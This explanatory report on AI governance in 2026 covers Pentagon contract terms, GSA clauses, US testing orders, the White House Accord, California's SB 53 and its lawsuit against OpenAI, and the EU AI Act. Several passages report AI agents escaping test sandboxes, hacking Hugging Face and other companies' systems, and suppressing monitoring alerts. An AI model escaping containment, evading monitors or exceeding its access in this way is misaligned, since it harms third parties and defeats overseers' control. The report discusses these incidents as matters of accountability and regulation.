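Google thus replaced a ban with a goal. No government is known to have asked for the change, which came seven months before the Pentagon first asked Anthropic for "all lawful uses". Google's stated reason suggests that it wanted more government work, so the prospect of military contracts may have influenced it, as it seems to have influenced OpenAI in 2024. Google had already dropped its published ban when Hegseth made the clause a general requirement.

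Google employees helped bring about the company's 2018 pledges, and some AI workers objected again in 2026. But the employees who supported Anthropic in court were protesting the government's treatment of a supplier, not their own employers' contracts. Their intervention did not prevent the May agreements.

| Company | Limits before | Limits after | Known government demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General ban on weapons use; no classified work | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied mostly to existing law and a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans | "All lawful uses", reported in 2026 |
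| Google | Pledges against weapons and some surveillance, until February 2025 | "Any lawful use" | None known in 2025; Hegseth's general rule from January 2026 |
| xAI | No specific military limits known | "Any lawful use" | Hegseth's general rule |
| Microsoft | Its own usage policies, with no general military ban | "Lawful operational use"; other terms secret | Hegseth's general rule |
| Amazon | No specific military limits known | "Lawful operational use"; other terms secret | Hegseth's general rule |

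The agreements in the table are weaker evidence that the Pentagon's demand changed companies' limits than their number suggests, because only OpenAI and Google are known to have had substantial limits to relax, and Google had already relaxed its own. The demand probably explains why OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", but it does not explain why OpenAI wanted the contract.

### Why a willing rival weakens a refusal

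If only one company makes a model the military needs, and it insists on a limit, officials must either accept the limit or do without the model. Once a rival offers a similar model without the limit, officials can switch. The company that refused loses the sale, and its rival gains the revenue and the experience of working with the military. The government loses only the difference in quality between the two models and the cost of switching.

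When the dispute with Anthropic broke out, the Pentagon had almost no alternative supplier, as Michael later admitted. xAI's agreement gave Hegseth an alternative just before he issued his ultimatum, and OpenAI's gave him another on the day the ultimatum expired. There is no evidence that officials planned this timing.

Switching still took seven months, so Anthropic's refusal did make things harder for the Pentagon. The quality of the replacements is harder to judge. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. But the official attributed the difference to features the Pentagon's platform lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so this is not good evidence that Claude was the better model.

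The next company to refuse will have less bargaining power, because the Pentagon now has several models in place. It says it signed the May agreements to avoid depending on one supplier. Warren cites a *New York Times* report that officials also hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. Having more suppliers serves both aims, since it makes any one company easier to replace and to pressure.

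An executive who expects a rival to take any contract their company turns down may conclude that refusing is pointless, and that accepting the work with a few limits is better than leaving it to a less careful company. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for all of them. OpenAI says several other leading developers generally share its red lines. If they had all insisted on them, the Pentagon would have had far fewer suppliers to choose from. OpenAI's request that the government offer every company the same terms might have created a common minimum, but it depended on the Pentagon's agreement and did not prevent a rival from accepting weaker limits.

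Anthropic's refusal may also have affected the terms OpenAI accepted. In its announcement, OpenAI answered Anthropic's objections on surveillance and weapons one by one, and within days it had obtained stricter contract wording on military surveillance. Anthropic's public stand probably made the weaker wording harder for OpenAI to defend, though criticism from OpenAI's own users and staff might have been enough to bring about the change.

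### Did civilian agencies adopt the same clause?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, proposed a similar term in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft came soon after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the law firm Burr & Forman discusses it in that context in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

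The draft went further in one respect than the clause the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, because it stated that a system "must not refuse" to produce answers or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A company would not have had to retrain its model, so refusals that came from training could have remained, but it might have had to switch off separate filters that enforced its usage policy. The draft would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms and made contractors responsible for the compliance of AI developers whose models they resold.

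Companies objected to many parts of the draft, and on 17 June GSA published a much narrower version without the lawful-purpose licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version let the government use a model only for the purposes defined in each contract, and only with the features that the supplier sold commercially. GSA also dropped a complete ban on foreign AI components, which industry had criticised too, so the changes were not necessarily a response to concerns about usage restrictions.

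GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency adopted it as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it act before completing a formal rule. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the government gets a licence to use the model, while the supplier usually keeps ownership. Neither account reports that the lawful-purpose wording or the ban on refusals returned, so GSA appears not to have adopted them.

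The final clause still overrides suppliers' commercial agreements where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). But the clause does not include a licence for every lawful purpose, so an ordinary usage restriction need not conflict with it. The clause also gives safety measures a small protection. FedScoop reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails.

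GSA also reduced the advantage of giving in first by publishing one draft for the whole industry and inviting comments, which let companies resist the same terms together. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon separately and mostly in private, and each had to decide what to accept without knowing what the other would sign.

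## Has American government also pushed companies towards more safety?

Several American measures favour more caution, including the GSA clause that requires contractors to report weakened guardrails. Federal officials have set up voluntary tests for new models, and six companies have signed a White House agreement on outside audits, but the Trump administration has made neither compulsory. California has gone further by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety framework. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about how carefully it tests its models.

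### Testing models before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with major developers to test their models before release. It tests for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Biden administration began this work and the Trump administration continued it. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can still release a model that worries the testers.

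On 2 June 2026 Trump added a second arrangement by signing Executive Order 14409, which concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". This helps explain why an administration that dislikes regulation wanted an early look at new models.

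*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design the process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

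Every step is optional for the developer. The order sets no minimum period of access and gives officials no power to delay a release or demand changes. It also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Industry had already helped to weaken the plan. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But even the May draft ruled out licensing. It would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead, according to Fortune (2026). PPC Land cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who attributed the delay to objections from industry and from David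 Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

Some lawyers expect the order to have more force than its wording suggests. Ropes & Gray (2026) call it "voluntary in form" but point out that it creates a permanent system for reviewing models. Taft, another law firm, thinks taking part may become an industry norm (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). A developer that sells to the military might hesitate to refuse the tests, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain three months earlier. But there is no public evidence that officials have threatened anyone over the tests.

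Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reviewed the finished framework at the White House on 3 and 4 August, according to the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). A company that takes part gives the government an early look at a powerful model, which the government did not have before. However, no company seems to have rewritten a published safety commitment because of the order or CAISI's tests.

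### The White House Accord

The administration asked companies to do more on safety after accidents over the summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

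The six companies promised four layers of checks, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks the same controls.
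4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The Accord is neither a law nor a contract with penalties, so no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if a court could enforce the Accord, it would be hard to apply strictly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. They did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could later become law.

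A company could also decline to sign. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, and there is no sign that the government penalised either company. The Pentagon treated Anthropic very differently, though both requests came from the same administration.

The Accord is still a published safety commitment, and the federal government helped obtain it. Its third layer adds little that is new in kind for Anthropic, which already had an outside party check each year whether it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Accord adds more for a company that has never let outsiders examine its controls. None of the six companies seems to have changed its own safety framework to match the Accord, though two months is a short time to appoint an auditor and form a board committee.

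The promises might also gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards, a regulator could treat the claim as deceptive advertising. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, is already conducting an industry-wide investigation. She warns that such investigations can take years. The FTC has published no findings from this one, and no company has publicly said that it changed its commitments because of the investigation.

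### California's law on safety frameworks

California first tried to regulate the most capable models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on their developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for recommendations instead. The following year he signed SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the first American law regulating developers of frontier models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

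SB 53 lets each company decide how to make its models safe. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If a large developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about how well it follows the framework.

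Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than criticism. Now the attorney general can punish it with a fine. A company can still openly withdraw a commitment, as long as it publishes the new policy and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented it.

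In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, California's AI safety law, and kept its wider promises in a separate voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The law led to a documented change at a company, but it mostly made existing practice mandatory, since Anthropic and many of its rivals had already published safety frameworks.

Making promises enforceable could lead a company's lawyers to advise it to promise less, or to use vaguer words, so that it is not penalized for falling short. The ban on misleading statements limits how far a company can exaggerate its precautions, but does not require it to promise strong ones. There is no evidence that Anthropic weakened its policy for this reason. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53.

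New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, who must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. No company has yet publicly attributed a change in its safety commitments to the act.

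### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration opposes much state regulation of AI. In the June order on testing, Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An earlier order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the law firm Taft.

The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring, and has little to do with catastrophic risks. The federal government does not appear to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court.

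Congress could do more than the Justice Department. In early June a group of Republicans and Democrats released a discussion draft of a bill that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill, and there is no sign that Congress has passed this one. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. If Congress overrode them without writing similar duties into federal law, companies could keep their safety frameworks, but following them would be voluntary again.

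### What California obtained from OpenAI in 2025

A state can also bargain with a company directly. When OpenAI, which began as a charity, wanted to reorganise its business in 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had unusual leverage over it because he supervises charitable assets. After investigating for a year and a half, he announced in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had "secured concessions", including that "safety will be prioritized". The binding agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

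OpenAI's safety commitments to California are stronger evidence of government influence than anything the federal measures have produced. State officials asked for the commitments, and OpenAI, which needed the state's approval, agreed to them during the negotiations. Rivals that needed no such approval are not known to have made the same promises to California. The main caveat is that OpenAI had already set up a safety committee in 2024, so the state probably made that committee harder to abandon rather than causing its creation.

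### California's suit against OpenAI

A year later Bonta concluded that OpenAI had not been careful enough. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, served a subpoena in late September, and sued the company on 16 November. His case depends on what OpenAI told the public about its testing.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits some safeguards while training and testing experimental models. The company had assured the public that it monitored these models closely and kept them in secure "sandboxes", computer environments isolated from the outside world. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and kept testing despite evidence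 that its safeguards were too weak.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, its monitoring failed at its purpose, whatever the court decides about the company's honesty. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

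Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Neither claim is made directly under SB 53. Both rest on laws that are much older than modern AI and apply to any business, so they might survive a federal law that overrode only the states' AI rules, depending on how Congress worded it.

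A company can reduce the risk of a deception claim either by testing more safely or by saying less about its safeguards. Saying less would not protect it from the nuisance claim, which concerns the danger itself, so that claim puts more direct pressure on how a company tests its models.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have recognised. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), he said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, warned affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI denies this. According to Myrow, the company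 replied that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe.

Pusateri's first point is a reasonable objection to blaming OpenAI alone for an industry-wide problem. It does not address the charge of deception, because a company can face the same danger as its rivals and still mislead people about how well it is prepared. OpenAI could have a better defence if it shows that its assurances described its real practices and that the escape was an unexpected failure. No court has ruled on these questions.

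The suit may also discourage AI companies from disclosing safety problems. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research report a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A rival might decide that publishing such findings helps prosecutors. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to publish all their research.

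Bonta seeks fines of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both named defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000. A court could find many more violations, for instance by counting misleading statements separately, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards.

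OpenAI had promised some of these improvements before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused those promises. After the July attack, which it called a "warning shot", OpenAI pledged more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and faster intervention when they misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The earlier investigation might have had some influence, since Bonta said his office had been involved "since the start", but the attack had already given OpenAI a strong reason to act.

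Other states are also pressing the company. Fifteen have demanded that it preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. At least eight had already sued it over a different safety issue, the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other users.

Ho also thinks the California case may produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. That evidence could let outsiders compare OpenAI's promises with its conduct, which they can't do from its published policies alone. But the two sides could settle first, and OpenAI might then accept new safety duties while keeping most of its records private.

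## What does the EU AI Act require of the largest AI developers?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further than California, which lets each large developer write its own safety plan and then holds it to that plan. The Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they have promised anything. A company that offers one of the most capable models in Europe must test it, reduce the dangers it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious accidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate or punish a breach until a year later, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Act leaves out AI used only for military purposes, so it mainly affects companies' development commitments.

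### Which models carry the extra duties

The Act's broadest category here is the general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Some of these models also count as having "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for dangers that come with the most advanced abilities, could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread through every product built on the model.

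Nobody can measure such a danger directly, so Article 51 starts by presuming that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher.

Engineers often estimate the training computation of a language model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens (pieces of text) it was trained on, and then by six. Meta's 2024 technical paper on Llama 3.1 gives 405 billion parameters for the largest version and about 15.6 trillion tokens:

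6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is nearly four times the threshold. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

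The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its abilities or influence are comparable. Officials consider factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users, and they presume a wide reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. The Scientific Panel, made up of up to 60 independent experts, can prompt them to act by formally alerting the AI Office to a possible risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

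A company can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, so it should know its duties in advance. But computation is a crude measure of danger, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. Designation can cover an efficient model that falls below the threshold, though only after someone has identified the model.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

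Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training material. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU, including all the large American developers, to appoint a representative in the EU.

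For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

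The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. Companies' own frontier safety frameworks already covered several of these.

The article does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is tolerable, so a company could claim to comply after doing rather little, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

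### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice fills in much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, help any provider to meet Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies whose models fall under Article 55. It asks a signatory to work through the following steps:

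1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will assess and manage systemic risks, and gives the document to the AI Office.
2. **Identify the risks.** It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others that its model might pose.
3. **Set acceptance criteria.** It defines levels of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explains which levels it will accept and why. The criteria must leave a margin for error.
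4. **Evaluate the model.** It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. Qualified outsiders must also test it, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.
5. **Reduce the risks.** It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or release it in stages. It must also guard against theft by outsiders and by its own staff.
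6. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time it releases the model, it normally has to hand over a Model Report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable.
7. **Disclose serious incidents.** After release it keeps monitoring the model and tells the AI Office when something goes badly wrong.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure such as a power grid, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which is a weakness if the company is slow to notice, as OpenAI was with the attack on Hugging Face.

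Most of this information goes to the regulator rather than the public. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only as far as doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risks. Anthropic may therefore disclose more to the public in its voluntary Risk Reports than European law requires, while the AI Office sees material that companies would otherwise keep private.

### When a risk is not acceptable

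Under the safety chapter, a signatory may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable by its own criteria. If it finds them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before proceeding. Depending on the problem, it must hold the model back, restrict who can use it and how, or withdraw it from the market. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The chapter mentions usage restrictions as one way to limit a model's release, so the kind of promise the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop can help a company comply in Europe.

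This rule closely resembles the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Under both, a company commits to stop if its safeguards are not good enough, but the company decides what "good enough" means, so a developer with lax criteria will rarely have to stop. The old pledge was stricter in one respect. It named a particular security standard and ruled out further training of certain models until Anthropic met it, while the Code gives a signatory more choice about how to respond.

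The European rule is harder to escape than Anthropic's pledge, which the company could remove by publishing a new policy. The European Commission confirms in its guidance on signing that a signatory can leave the Code at any time. Article 55 would still require that company to reduce systemic risks, and it would have to convince the AI Office that it was doing so by some other method.

Unlike Anthropic's own duty to delay, which now depends on what its rivals are doing, the Code's rule on unacceptable risks has no exception for competition. A company could try to write such an exception into its acceptance criteria, for example by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from models already on sale, but it would have to defend that argument to a regulator.

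Anthropic signed the Code before it rewrote its own policy and was still a signatory in September 2026, so dropping the pledge did not release it from the European rule. It is uncertain how much the rule would restrain the company, because Anthropic sets its own criteria and the AI Office has not yet publicly challenged any developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

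In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are much smaller, and the safety chapter matters little to those that build no model with systemic risk. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. When it announced its decision in July 2025, the company called the copyright provisions an overreach and argued that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. So the safety duties do not seem to have been what put xAI off.

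Meta, which makes the Llama and Muse models, refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on LinkedIn in July 2025, writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also thought it would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hold back European businesses that wanted to build on them.

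Kaplan's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention acceptance criteria, outside evaluators or a five-day deadline for reporting a breach. The usual reply is that a code exists to supply such details, and that a company that dislikes them may comply in another way. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code has only the Act's general wording to guide it. Refusing makes sense mainly for a company that expects to persuade the Commission, or eventually a court, to accept less than the Code requires.

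The Commission says companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Under its guidance, a company that does not sign must report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code's. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. For signatories, the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow the Code.

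Meta therefore has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as OpenAI or Google, and faces the same maximum fines. Refusing to sign the Code is not an offence, and signing it does not protect a company that breaks the Act, though the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The main legal difference between signing and not signing is how a company shows that it complies. In practice, the gap analysis means that even companies that rejected the Code are measured against it, which Kaplan could fairly cite as evidence that the Code is less voluntary than it looks.

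The Commission promised initial leniency to companies that signed the Code. It said it would not treat them as having broken the Code merely because they had not carried out every commitment immediately, and it recognised that some security measures would take time. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

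### What the Commission can do to a company

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the main powers, which become more severe if a company does not cooperate or officials find a serious danger.

The AI Office usually begins by requesting documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider has to give access to the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so officials will often be judging models that people already use.

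Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider that it finds has intentionally or negligently breached Article 53 or 55, refused access to a model, ignored an order to correct a problem, or given false or misleading information. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could fine a developer with a worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, because the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore in theory be fined 30 per cent of its annual sales, although the Act requires any fine to be proportionate.

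These are maximums, and the Commission must hear the company before it decides. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a single penalty, which is probably true for a developer that earns most of its money from one or two models.

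The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support its model testing.

It also relies on tips. Engineers and other insiders can report suspected violations anonymously through a secure inbox, and a business that has built a product on another provider's model can complain about that provider. Members of the public have less access because the general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security.

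Even with more staff, the office would depend heavily on what companies tell it. In November 2026, civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders about this problem. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results for itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). For example, the threshold for systemic risk is based on how much computation a developer used, which only the developer knows for certain.

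### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. All recipients had to answer questions about their general duties, and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

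Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that a separate set of questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later gave lower numbers, about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. These add up to roughly 30, so the first report may have counted both groups together.

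The companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company if it still doesn't reply. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reported that Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

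The Commission sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work along with its requests on safety. Virkkunen has described such evaluations as an obligation under the Act for very capable models, but Article 55 does not explicitly require them. The detailed rule is in the Code. If the Commission holds every developer to that rule, Meta will have a stronger case that officials are using a voluntary document to extend the law.

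After the summer's accidents, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss cases in which developers had lost control of their models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

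On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If so, a stricter reporting duty would not help much by itself, because companies cannot report what they have not detected. Better monitoring would help, and Article 55 arguably already requires it to reduce the risk of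 losing control.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's incidents, which happened during tests.

An unnamed Commission official said the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation and says it could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

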